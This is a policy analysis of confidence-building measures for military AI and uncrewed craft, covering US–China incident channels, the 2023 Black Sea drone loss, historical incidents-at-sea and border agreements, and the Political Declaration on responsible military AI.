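A mark showing only that nobody is aboard would be easier to believe, and it would still let a captain know that a collision would kill nobody on the other vessel. Shugart also wants a signal for craft that their operators no longer control. Ships that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require already show two red lights, one above the other. An uncrewed boat could show an equivalent when its control link or steering fails. A government might fake the signal, but repeated use would at least embarrass its navy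 by making its boats look unreliable.

States could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as a demilitarised zone, an airliner route or waters that two countries claim. Observers could check compliance fairly well for large surface vessels but poorly for small submarines. The political drawbacks are greater, because the areas most in need of such a rule are those whose ownership is disputed, and a government that withdraws its drones may seem to be giving up its claim.

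*Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024), an article based on the CNAS work, suggests a way to postpone the territorial argument. Governments would agree in advance on the types of area where uncrewed craft must be unarmed, without mapping specific locations, and either military could announce such an area when tension rose. However, navies would have to disarm some of their craft just when they most expect to need them.

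### The drone over the Black Sea

The loss of an American drone on 14 March 2023 shows how these rules might work in practice. In international airspace over the Black Sea, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft, flew in front of it and eventually struck it. The drone crashed into the sea.

Shugart writes that these manoeuvres would have broken the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which still applies between the United States and Russia, if the American aircraft had carried a crew. The 1972 agreement requires pilots to approach the other side's aircraft with great caution, but it defines "aircraft" as manned aircraft only, so the fighter pilot's duty of caution did not extend to the drone.

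The general law of the sea still applied. Any state may fly over the high seas, but it must have due regard for other states' freedom to do the same, whether its aircraft are crewed or uncrewed. However, this duty doesn't set a minimum distance or prohibit specific manoeuvres. Russia denied that its fighter had touched the drone and said that the drone had entered airspace Russia had closed for its war in Ukraine. Closed areas cause further problems when one side declares them unilaterally.

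An amended agreement would first extend the definition of "aircraft" to uncrewed military aircraft, whether a person or software flies them. It could then forbid pilots to release fuel onto such an aircraft or cut across its nose at close range. Shugart's proposals for the United States and China would also ban blinding a drone's navigation sensors or its control and communication systems. They would require the drone's operator to fly it in a way that minimises danger to others and, where feasible, to be reachable on an agreed frequency.

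The CNAS study argues that such measures probably would not have prevented the incident, because they would not physically protect a drone from a pilot who meant to drive it away. Russian pilots had also harassed MQ-9s over Syria, so ignorance of safe flying norms is an unlikely explanation. The amended rule would have given the United States a specific clause to cite, most obviously at the two navies' regular consultations. The rule would be more useful after a genuine accident, when a pilot had misjudged the distance and both governments wanted an agreed way to say so.

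### From a declaration to an agreement

Shugart proposes to close such gaps between the United States and China in three steps. The United States would first declare that it will follow the rules with its own uncrewed craft, whatever China does. Allies and partners that accept the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea would make similar declarations. The study suggests nine, including Japan, the Philippines, Indonesia and France. The United States would keep the right to suspend its promise at any time.

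The United States and China would next use their existing maritime talks to make small changes to existing texts. The 2014 memorandum defines military vessels narrowly. Under it, commanders should not shine lights at another ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but it does not mention blinding a camera or jamming a control link. Both governments would also keep the right to suspend these changes.

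The final step is a fuller agreement with common radio frequencies, protection for sensors and communications, and a ban on carrying nuclear weapons on uncrewed ships, aircraft or submarines. Either side could exempt its uncrewed craft from everything except the nuclear ban for as long as it wished, which makes the agreement easy to sign and to leave. The nuclear ban is an odd choice for the only clause that neither side may suspend, because according to the study it is nearly impossible to check. The choice makes sense if neither government wants nuclear-armed drones anyway, but then the ban would change little.

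Some of the gaps are in rules that the two countries cannot change alone. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports Shugart's complaint that existing rules require things an uncrewed ship cannot do, such as keeping sailors on lookout around the clock. In early 2024, the UN bodies for shipping and civil aviation were still working on drafts.

### Testing the proposals on a crisis

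CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, tested these options in a tabletop exercise that Shugart developed with Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme. In the scenario, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States had sent a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides had many uncrewed craft in the area. The players included current and former American officials, military officers, diplomats, academics and staff from AI companies. According to Founders Pledge, which helped fund the workshop and sent an observer, the organisers divided the players into groups and asked how the crisis might unfold with different measures already in place.

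The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China rejected them, or accepted and then ignored them. Shugart gave Breaking Defense three reasons. The United States would probably program its craft that way anyway. A public declaration would put pressure on China and set the terms of later talks. American craft that followed the rules would add less to the confusion, much as a careful driver has fewer accidents even among reckless ones.

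The first reason somewhat weakens the other two. If American craft would follow the rules anyway, the declaration reduces risk only by making their behaviour easier to predict. It does so only slightly, because Washington can suspend the declaration at will. Shugart himself warns that an American first move might make China more suspicious.

The exercise also suggested that the measures might fail in a full-blown crisis, because both sides could set them aside and use uncrewed craft to show resolve. Shooting down a drone is a stronger act than protesting but a milder one than killing a pilot. Shugart calls this a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation and thinks it could be stabilising. The Black Sea incident fits his view, since the United States lost an expensive aircraft and did not respond with force. Rules that protected drones as strictly as crewed aircraft would remove this option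 if governments obeyed them. But governments that regard drones as safe targets will probably attack them more often, and one of those attacks may go wrong.

An exercise like this can find gaps in a draft, but it is a poor way to estimate how much a measure lowers the risk of war, because each group's choices depend so much on its members. Founders Pledge's list of participants also mentions no Chinese officials. One attendee guessed that the group had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems than everyone combined had spent before. That may well be true, and it shows how little these ideas have been tested.

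### Openness about test and evaluation

Rules for encounters do not make the software itself more reliable. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that governments also share test procedures and civilian safety research, publicly stress the importance of testing, and agree on common standards. They compare the shared research to the 1975 Apollo–Soyuz space mission, in which American and Soviet scientists worked together on something other than weapons.

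The United States urges other countries to check that new weapons are legal under the law of war and says it does so itself, but it keeps its reviews of particular weapons confidential. A defence ministry could likewise publish which tests an AI system must pass and who signs them off, without releasing any results.

This measure may have more effect inside the government that adopts it than abroad, because a rival could not confirm that anyone followed the published procedure. After the Pentagon adopted principles for reliable and governable AI in 2020, officials who wanted more testing could cite them to colleagues who wanted to move faster. This effect does not depend on China or Russia believing that the Pentagon follows the principles. But a government that publishes principles and visibly ignores them damages its own credibility and that of the principles.

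### Keeping humans in nuclear decisions

A pledge of human control over nuclear launch would rule out any system that could fire without a human order. The pledge could take any form from a general's remark to a treaty. In 2019 Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, said he strongly favoured military AI but would "pause" at its use in nuclear command and control. Presidents or prime ministers could make that position formal policy, alone or together.

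Outsiders could not check whether states kept such a pledge, but Horowitz and Scharre think that cheating would do little harm to the other signatories, because most states would sign only if the pledge matched their existing plans. For the same reason, the pledge would mostly record existing restraint, although it might make a later government slower to abandon that restraint and give newer nuclear powers a reason to explain their own procedures.

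A government that fears a first strike may want automatic retaliation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that countries have less reason to take dangerous risks with nuclear AI when they are confident that their forces would survive an attack. If so, having submarines and mobile missiles may do more to keep humans in control of a state's nuclear weapons than signing an agreement to do so.

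Horowitz and Scharre also discuss a ban on uncrewed nuclear-armed craft. They limit it to craft that can return to base, such as bombers, so it would not cover one-way weapons like Poseidon, the nuclear torpedo Russia has been developing. Shugart's version has no such limit, but it would bind only the United States and China. One expert told CNAS that it might also conflict with the American policy of not discussing whether a particular ship carries nuclear weapons.

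### Hotlines and incident notification

A hotline for AI incidents would need technical staff as well as leaders, since someone has to explain what a system did and why. The United States and China already have a line between their leaders and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, find that these channels are too slow and too political, and have too few people who understand AI. The Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Nobody in Beijing answered American calls on the leaders' line after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001.

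Elmgren and Koh, who work on US–China policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore propose a new civilian-run channel. One option is for the US State Department to run the American end with the government's AI testing centre, while China's foreign ministry works with the country's internet regulator. Notification would be voluntary. Officials would use the channel for routine exchanges between emergencies, so that they knew it worked and who would answer. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise say that the two governments "need a habit of talking".

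A broader design comes from Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. Their standing dialogue would have four functions:

- working out shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
- exchanging information regularly about risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
- setting procedures for notifying the other side of an incident;
- consulting afterwards and reviewing what happened.

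The proposal is modelled on the 1998 maritime consultations. Its premise, drawn from past experience, is that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both governments benefit. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives. For military AI in the physical world, however, the proposal would adapt existing defence channels, including the telephone link. The two governments would then discuss an accident between two drones through the kind of channel that China has left unused during past disputes. A civilian channel might survive a quarrel better, but its staff would have to get the facts from a military that may not want to share them.

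### What counts as an AI incident

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese announcements, neither of which defines "incident" in its sentence about the channel. Soon afterwards, the Chinese business site Huxiu reported in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) that the two governments had not settled who decides when a threat to national security is serious enough to report, or whether one side may set that threshold alone.

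Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". The definition excludes slow problems, such as a system that gradually becomes less accurate. They would also send clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels.

A near miss shows how hard it is to apply this to armed forces. Huxiu relays a CNN report that in spring 2026, during the conflict with Iran, an American intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment,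 and China's foreign ministry said it did not know of the matter.

If the account is accurate, an AI error nearly caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers. Yet it probably would not count as an incident under Elmgren and Koh's definition, because it did not require a large-scale response. The United States would also have had little wish to report it, because that meant admitting both the error and the plan to board. If the troops had boarded, the United States would have had good reason to explain the mistake quickly. But China would then have faced a deliberate act by the American military, which Elmgren and Koh would address elsewhere.

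Participants in a US–China expert dialogue warn of an even more urgent case, in which an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network and leave leaders minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). Elmgren and Koh want their channel to carry technical facts and leave out arguments about who was responsible, but in those minutes leaders would most need to know who was responsible.

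A definition for military use might work better if it were based on whether the other side could mistake an event for an attack, rather than on how much damage the event had done. It would then cover a drone that strayed over a border and harmed nobody. It would also lead to more calls, and officials who receive too many minor notices may stop treating them as urgent.

### Expert dialogues and shared exercises

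Much of the work on definitions can start before governments are ready to negotiate. In Track II dialogues, academics and former officials from rival countries meet without authority to commit anyone. Horowitz and Scharre think this lack of authority keeps the risk low but also limits the benefit, although participants sometimes enter government later and use what they learned. Direct talks between militaries could do more. Officers could ask how a particular drone will behave before it arrives in disputed waters, and their counterparts could answer without the public at home listening.

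Exercises show whether officials could use what the talks produce. UNIDIR ran one at five regional consultations in 2025, described in Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026). Participants played officials in an escalating conflict who had two months to buy three AI systems: equipment to jam enemy signals, a swarm of surveillance drones and a decision-support system for commanders. For each system, they voted for three of ten safeguards.

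Participants' priorities varied with the system. For the jamming equipment, they mainly wanted reliability, control over maintenance and access to the supplier's training and test data. For the swarm, they stressed reliability and repeated performance reviews. For the decision-support system, they stressed regular legal reviews because its advice could directly affect civilians. Independent audits got few votes overall, and almost none in the consultation for West Asia and the Middle East.

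In the second part, which the European and North American group had no time for, participants reviewed what happened after a system was used. The system worked as intended but had unintended consequences, and they also had to deal with a malfunction. They proposed suspending the system at once and sending a forensic team to find out whether it had failed or someone had interfered with it. They would also have checked the supplier's liability and informed the public and neighbouring states. To prevent a repeat, they suggested off switches, zones where the system could not operate, and screens showing commanders the expected harm to civilians.

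The votes in the first part make some of these plans look difficult. Many participants wanted to take over all maintenance from the supplier, but most admitted that their countries lacked the people and skills to do it. After an accident, such a country would depend on a foreign company to explain what went wrong, and without an independent audit, its neighbours would have little reason to believe the explanation. The votes reflect the participants' own views and not their governments' policies, but the lack of skilled staff still limits any notification scheme, because governments need those staff to find the faults they would report.

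UNIDIR's players worked through a fictional conflict, mostly alongside others from their own region. A harder exercise would bring together officers from two rival militaries, present them with the same collision between uncrewed vessels, and have them use the real contact lists and notification forms. The officers would find out whether anyone answers the phone numbers listed. Each side would also learn something about how the other reacts under pressure, which gives both a reason to hesitate about taking part.

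## What earlier risk-reduction agreements achieved

No two rivals appear to have signed an incidents agreement for autonomous craft, so advocates of such an agreement base their case on older agreements between armed forces. Some of these worked well, but others did little to stop the behaviour they covered.

| Agreement | Legal status | How it works | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Binding | Rules for ships and aircraft, complaints through naval attachés, a yearly review | About 100 incidents a year before, about 40 a year two years later |
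| US–Soviet launch notification agreement, 1988 | Binding | At least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches | Notices continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022; nobody can count the false alarms they prevented |
| India–China border agreements, 1993–2013 | Binding | No firing near the line, limits on aircraft, meetings between commanders | No deaths in clashes from late 1975 until June 2020, then at least 24 in one night |
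| US–China maritime consultation agreement, 1998 | Binding | Regular meetings, few rules | No reliable count; serious incidents in 2001, 2002 and 2009 |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | Not binding | Common signals and procedures for navies | No reliable count |
| US–China memorandum on encounters, 2014 | Not binding | Rules for ships, extended to aircraft in 2015 | Over 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the decade before |

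The 1972, 1988 and 1998 agreements are all binding. The first two have the best records, but the 1998 agreement prevented little, so legal force does not explain the difference.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews bumped each other's ships, flew low over each other's decks, aimed weapons at each other and shone searchlights at ships' bridges. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the USS *Walker*, collided with Soviet destroyers on two successive days. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, wanted the government to consider letting the navy open fire. The United States instead proposed talks in April 1968. The Soviet government did not accept until November 1970, according to a paper by the naval historian David Winkler in Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996).

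The agreement required captains to keep well clear of each other and banned mock attacks and aerobatics over ships. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side also had to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints went through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and officers from both navies met once a year to review them.

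Advocates usually cite the drop in incidents from 100 a year to 40. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) repeats this rough figure from an article by a retired American admiral. The size of the drop depends on the starting year. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) reports that incidents had already fallen markedly from late 1968 through 1969, without an agreement, and rose again in 1970. A comparison that starts in a bad year will tend to show an improvement whether or not the agreement had any effect.

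Any of three other changes could have reduced incidents without an agreement. Redden and Saunders think both governments had come to fear that a collision could escalate, perhaps to nuclear war. Soviet spy ships and aircraft now operated off American coasts, so they were as exposed to harassment as the American ones. Relations between the two countries were also improving.

The agreement's first test came during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposing sides. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them, and distance cannot explain this because the two fleets were in the same waters.

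Relations collapsed after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The following April, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of committing eight violations while the American ship *Harlan County* watched a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review in Moscow. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that a legal adviser argued against this because it might let the Soviet government claim that the Americans had broken the agreement and would have to renegotiate it, and because the review was the proper place to complain. The Americans attended but declined the lavish outings.

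The responses to particular complaints are better evidence of the agreement's effect than the yearly totals. In 1983 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, his officers raised it at the next review and it stopped. The Americans also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers after the Soviet side objected. Later that year a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and the Soviet navy interfered with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes how the interference stopped when the United States invoked the agreement. Improving relations cannot explain this, because relations in 1983 were very poor.

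Much of this evidence comes from American officers and officials who ran the agreement and had reason to think well of it. Still, both navies kept attending its reviews. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) records one in Washington that July, five years after Russia annexed Crimea.

### The Black Sea collisions of 1988

On 12 February 1988, two American warships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea. The United States held that any warship may cross another country's territorial sea without permission if it does no harm on the way, a right called innocent passage. Soviet rules allowed this only on listed routes, none of them in the Black Sea. A Soviet frigate radioed the *Caron* that it was "authorized to strike", and Soviet ships then deliberately hit both vessels. The damage was minor, although two of the *Yorktown*'s missiles were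 left unusable.

*Diplomacy at Sea* (Aceves, 1993) reproduces the *Caron*'s report, which called the collision a violation of the Incidents at Sea Agreement. That was debatable, because the agreement covers the high seas and the ships were in territorial waters. More importantly, the Soviet captains were enforcing their government's view of its border, not misjudging a distance. Aceves also lists earlier trouble in the Black Sea, including more than thirty mock missile attacks on two American destroyers in August 1979 and cannon fire into the wake of another in 1984. The annual reviews had worked well for harassment on the open ocean but had not stopped it in the Black Sea.

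A legal settlement ended the dispute in September 1989, when the two governments jointly declared that all warships have the right of innocent passage without notice or permission. Pedrozo attributes this to a shared interest, since the Soviet Union by then had an ocean-going navy and wanted the same access to other countries' coastal waters.

### The United States and China

The 1998 agreement copied the regular meetings of the 1972 agreement but not its detailed rules. Redden and Saunders add that the Americans wanted to use the meetings to discuss how ships and aircraft should manoeuvre, while the Chinese wanted to discuss politics.

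The Chinese pilot died in the collision near Hainan in April 2001, and China held the crew of the American surveillance plane for eleven days. In March 2009, five Chinese vessels surrounded an unarmed American surveillance ship, the *Impeccable*. Two of them, both cargo ships, tried to snag the sonar cable the *Impeccable* was towing and then stopped in its path.

Redden and Saunders attribute these incidents to a dispute over American surveillance rather than a shortage of rules. China considers surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast hostile and illegal, while the United States considers it routine and lawful. In their view, China harasses the ships and aircraft to make surveillance riskier, so that the United States will do less of it. They compare this to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", in which one side deliberately creates a danger that neither fully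 controls. A safety rule can do little when one side wants the other to feel unsafe. One Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety, but "we care about national security more".

The same two navies behaved professionally towards each other in the Gulf of Aden, where both were hunting pirates. The sailors and the written rules were much the same as off China's coast, but neither government claimed the waters or objected to the other's presence. This is probably the closest the record comes to a controlled comparison, although having a shared enemy must also have improved their behavior.

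Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer who worked on the 1998 negotiations, opposed a stricter US–China agreement modelled on the 1972 one, partly because it would bind only the armed forces. After 2001, the Chinese navy and air force became more careful around American ships and aircraft, but harassment then came from China's fisheries and ocean agencies, and later from fishing boats and cargo ships. American crews therefore hardly noticed an improvement, although a count of naval incidents would have shown one.

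The two 2014 documents did not solve this problem. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea applies to navies but not coast guards, and it has no body to settle disputes. The US–China memorandum is more detailed, and the two governments added rules for aircraft in 2015. If Redden and Saunders were right that a shortage of rules was not the problem, these additions would change little.

Later figures fit that prediction. The Pentagon's annual report, quoted in Fox News' *White House steps up effort to repair China relations*, documented over 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, and around 100 similar incidents involving allies and partners. There were more intercepts of American aircraft in those two years than in the previous ten, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Pentagon footage shows hundreds of 'highly concerning' intercepts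 by Chinese planes*, so the yearly rate had risen at least fivefold. At sea, a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of an American one in the Taiwan Strait in June 2023, according to *China's air and maritime coercion* by ASPI, an Australian research institute.

Not all of the 180 intercepts violated the memorandum. The American commander in the region, Admiral John Aquilino, acknowledged that some were not unsafe or unprofessional, though he called all of them concerning, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. The total is also hard to interpret without the number of flights, because more flights create more opportunities for intercepts.

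Political relations explain the timing better than the rules do. In August 2022, China cancelled the meetings under the 1998 agreement because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The meetings resumed in April 2024. By then American officials were reporting far fewer risky intercepts, a decline they dated to Biden's meeting with Xi in November 2023, though the text of the memorandum had not changed. In 1980, by contrast, the Americans still went to Moscow despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

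### The India–China border

India and China have never agreed on where their Himalayan border runs. Between 1993 and 2013 they signed several agreements to keep the peace along the "line of actual control" that separates their forces. The 1996 agreement forbids both sides from opening fire within two kilometres of the line or flying combat aircraft within ten. Local commanders hold regular meetings and can call each other.

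The last deaths in a clash on the India-China border had been in October 1975, almost eighteen years before the first agreement. Both governments credited the agreements for the decades without deaths, but the calm had begun before them. The agreements may have helped to preserve it, especially after a tense stand-off in 1986 and 1987.

On the night of 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley with stones, clubs and iron rods. Twenty Indians died and, by China's count, four Chinese. The agreements had failed to keep the patrols apart, but neither side broke the ban on shooting, and that may have prevented a much bigger battle. The ban did not hold for long. India gave its commanders more freedom to use firearms, and by September each side was accusing the other of firing warning shots.

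In the 1996 agreement, the two sides acknowledged that some provisions could not work fully until they agreed where the line was. They exchanged maps of only the middle section, the least disputed one. Elsewhere, two patrols could meet, each believing the other had crossed the line.

A smaller incident in December 2017 is more relevant to autonomous systems. An Indian surveillance drone crossed the line and crashed on the Chinese side. India said a technical fault had cut the drone's contact with its operators, and that Indian border troops had alerted their Chinese counterparts at once. China protested the violation of its airspace, and the matter ended there. The existing contacts were enough to handle the incident, although it helped that the drone was unarmed and that a long stand-off elsewhere on the border had ended a few months earlier.

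### Missile-launch notifications

Since 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have given each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. The notice gives the date, the launch area and the expected impact area. The governments send it through two centres that they set up in 1987 and staff around the clock.

Russia and the United States kept exchanging these notices through the worst breakdown in their relations since the Cold War. In February 2023, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, and stopped sending the missile data the treaty required. By then, the two sides had exchanged about 25,000 notifications under the treaty. Launch notices continued under the separate 1988 agreement. In November 2024, Russia warned the United States about half an hour before it fired a new missile,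 the Oreshnik, at Ukraine, although the missile's range was too short for the 1988 agreement to apply.

Russia might send these notices even without an agreement, because it does not want American officers to mistake a test for an attack. The agreement probably adds only a standard form, a known address and staff who expect the message. Such details matter. In January 1995, Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, reportedly for the first time.

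### Did the agreements cause the restraint?

Governments tend to sign agreements they already want to keep. The Soviet Union ignored the American offer for two and a half years and accepted when it had its own reasons to want safer seas. Winkler's 1996 paper lists several possible ones. The Soviet merchant fleet had grown from two million tons of cargo capacity after the Second World War to more than thirteen million, and the US Navy could have harassed it anywhere. The Soviet navy would also gain prestige at home as the only service with a direct link to its American counterpart. A government with such motives might have restrained its ships even without an agreement.

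Researchers who study treaties have the same difficulty. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* calls it perhaps the hardest obstacle to measuring the effects of these treaties, because nobody assigns states to treaties at random.

However, a government that wants restraint may not have careful captains. During the talks in 1971, a senior Soviet officer told an American delegate that his navy had put officers in their early thirties in command of its new missile ships. He worried that some lacked the maturity and ship-handling skill for the job, and said this was one reason for inviting the Americans. On this account, Soviet admirals already wanted restraint but could not rely on their commanders to show it. The agreement gave them a clear order to issue, and they learned from American complaints who was ignoring it. An agreement can therefore change what happens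 at sea even if only willing states sign it, though it can do little when a government has ordered the dangerous behaviour.

### Whether treaties in general do better

Unless treaties do better, the mixed record of these agreements is not a fair objection to relying on them. In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* the first systematic review of treaties' effects. They searched 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured those effects, and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones.

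Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The reviewers found that treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime affairs had no measurable effect. Of four design features they examined in these other fields, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, concludes that treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

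This finding weakens the case for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because few of its supporters expect the United States, Russia and China to accept sanctions for breaking it. It also weakens the case for confidence-building measures, which rely on transparency and complaints, the features that showed no benefit.

Two other results favour small or informal agreements. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups seemed to have larger effects. Effects were also largest around signing, and Hoffman's own account in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* adds that they were much smaller at ratification and absent when the treaty entered into force. The reviewers infer that treaties work mainly by socializing governments during the negotiations. If so, a political declaration might have much of the same effect, though the review did not test one.

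The review, however, is a poor guide to the agreements in this section. It covered only treaties with more than two parties, so it excluded the Incidents at Sea Agreement and every other binding agreement in the table. Failing to detect an effect also does not prove there was none, particularly for security treaties, which aim to prevent rare events. Self-selection can make a weak treaty look effective when the states that join already behave well, or make a treaty look harmful when states sign for show. The reviewers suggest something like this for the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the studies associated with more child labour.

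### The conditions for success, applied to AI

The agreements that worked had several things in common. The professionals who ran them shared an interest in avoiding accidents. The rules were narrow, the two sides met or exchanged messages routinely, and each could see what the other did. Neither side was using the encounters to contest a border. Military AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

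Naval officers in 1972 shared an interest in avoiding deaths at sea. That interest is weaker when a vessel has no crew, and governments already treat drones as safer targets than piloted aircraft. But just as Soviet admirals worried about their young captains, a navy may be unsure how its own autonomous boats will behave near a rival's warships. That uncertainty gives it a reason to accept rules for the boats and to want a way of explaining a mistake. This motive will fade as commanders come to trust their machines, whether or not the trust is justified.

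It is also less clear who should attend the meetings. The 1972 agreement worked partly because admirals could order their captains to change their behavior. An admiral who hears a complaint about an autonomous boat may have to refer it to a software company, whose engineers have had no contact with the other navy and may not know why the boat acted as it did.

Negotiators can choose to keep an agreement narrow. In 1972 they left out submarines and dropped a Soviet proposal for fixed minimum distances, which American officials feared would hinder their intelligence-gathering and set a bad legal precedent. Rules for uncrewed vessels at sea could be just as modest. A dialogue on "military AI" as a whole would be closer to the US–China meetings under the 1998 agreement, where each side brought its own agenda.

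Captains could follow an instruction to keep "well clear" because they knew roughly what other sailors meant by it. Engineers will usually have to turn the phrase into a distance or train a system on examples of what counts as clear. Two navies could interpret the rule differently, so both could follow it and still alarm each other. They would then have to reopen the argument over fixed distances or learn by watching what distance the other keeps.

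Annual meetings are easy to arrange but may be too slow for software, because the program that caused an incident may no longer be in use by the time officers discuss it. However, a navy that accepts a complaint can correct the software on every vessel of the same type with one update, whereas Lehman's Soviet counterparts had to pass the message to each ship and rely on its captain to comply.

How much of a military's conduct the other side can see depends on how AI is used. After a collision between uncrewed boats, both navies could bring photographs and logs to a review, much as they did for crewed ships, although the photographs would not show who or what was in control. With decision-support software, the other side sees nothing until a human acts on the advice. An agreement on such software would have no record comparable to a ship's log unless the states chose to create and share one.

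Territorial disputes are the most serious obstacle, because AI does nothing to resolve them. Rival drones are most likely to meet in places such as the South China Sea, the Himalayan border and the Black Sea, and in all three a government has used dangerous encounters to press a claim. Uncrewed craft may make that tactic more attractive, since a government can risk a collision without risking a pilot. A government can also have a coast guard or a private company confront its rivals, as China did with fishing boats, and an agreement between navies would not cover them.

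Nuclear early warning meets more of the conditions. No territory is in dispute, a launch is visible to satellites and radar, and a state that sends a notice protects itself. The two centres already exchange messages in a fixed format, which software could read. If AI systems come to screen warning data, the governments could agree to feed launch notices directly into them, so that avoiding another false alarm like the one over the Norwegian rocket would not depend on someone passing on a letter. But a forged notice might then cause the software to ignore a real attack, so officers would still have to check each notice against radar data.

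## How informal agreements on military AI have fared

Agreements about warships and missile launches provide only indirect evidence about AI. Since 2023, governments have also made non-binding agreements about military AI itself. A fair assessment of these agreements must distinguish their terms, who accepted them, what governments did to carry them out, and whether armed forces behaved differently as a result. A large number of endorsements is little evidence that armed forces changed their behavior.

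### The Political Declaration

The United States presented a first version of the Political Declaration in The Hague in February 2023 and a revised one that November. The final text lists ten practices. Among other things, it says states should review whether new AI capabilities are lawful, have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, and test systems throughout their working lives. States should also train operators to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not ban any weapons or provide for inspections.

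The February version also called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was the only commitment aimed directly at the danger that many specialists rank highest. The November version omits it, and it was removed while the State Department was looking for more endorsers.

By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including Japan, South Korea, Israel and most of NATO. China, Russia and India had not. The declaration therefore covers many armed forces that already cooperate, but almost no pairs of rivals whose drones might collide.

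The endorsers met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up working groups on assurance (which includes testing), accountability and oversight. This work was useful to ministries that had no policy on military AI and wanted to adopt an existing one. But the process depended on the State Department, which kept the list of endorsers and organized the meeting. The Trump administration has shown little interest in the process since taking office in January 2025.

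The declaration required little change from the United States. The Pentagon had adopted five principles for AI in 2020 (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable), and most of the declaration's ten practices restate them. For example, the clause on reducing unintended bias corresponds to "equitable", and the clause on switching a system off corresponds to "governable". American compliance in 2023 is therefore poor evidence that the declaration works.

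The Pentagon's actions after the change of government are a better test of the declaration. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, cut the staff of the office that independently oversees weapons testing by about half. He described the cut as removing duplication, and it was not aimed at AI, since the office covers all major weapons. The January 2026 strategy to accelerate military AI treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than fielding imperfectly aligned systems. Neither step clearly breaks the declaration, because the declaration's standard is "appropriate" testing and each government decides what is appropriate. The declaration does not seem to have stopped either step or even made it awkward.

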